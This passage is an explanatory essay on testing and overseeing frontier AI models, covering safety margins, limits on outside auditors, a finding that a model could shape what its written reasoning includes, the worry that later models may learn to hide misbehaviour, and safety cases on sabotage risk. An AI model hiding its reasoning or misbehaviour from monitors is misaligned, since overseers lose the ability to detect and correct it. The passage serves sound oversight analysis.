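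A safety margin allows for what the tests miss if it is large enough. On Irregular's challenges, the success rate rose from 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 38% for Astra, and OpenAI published the two models' system cards eight weeks apart. If a developer had set a threshold at 35% and an alert at 25%, Sol would have triggered neither and Astra would have passed both. A margin has to cover the progress a developer expects before its next test, so a developer that tests more often can use a smaller margin.

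Outside auditors can reduce the conflict of interest only if they have access, time and freedom to publish. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but notes that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

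The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested how easily people can monitor Astra. It found that Astra could follow instructions about what to include in or leave out of its written reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a warning sign, but the institute didn't have enough time to finish testing Astra as an agent, so it made no claim about whether the model can evade monitors in practice. An auditor can't give a developer clearance on the basis of incomplete tests.

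METR also considers access to a finished model insufficient. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. A later model that appears to misbehave less might be safer, or it might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR argues that telling these apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which a normal pre-release test doesn't provide.

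A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to write safety cases. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 comes close to being one. In it, Anthropic argues that the model is unlikely to act on its own in harmful ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and calls the risk "very low but not negligible".

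A safety case is useful because critics can challenge each step separately. They might accept that a model lacks a certain ability but dispute that the company's monitors would catch an attempt to hide it. However, a long argument can sound more certain than it is. If it depends on five independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, it has only about a 77% chance of holding. Those percentages would also be judgements, but writing them down would let an auditor see which claim most needs further testing.
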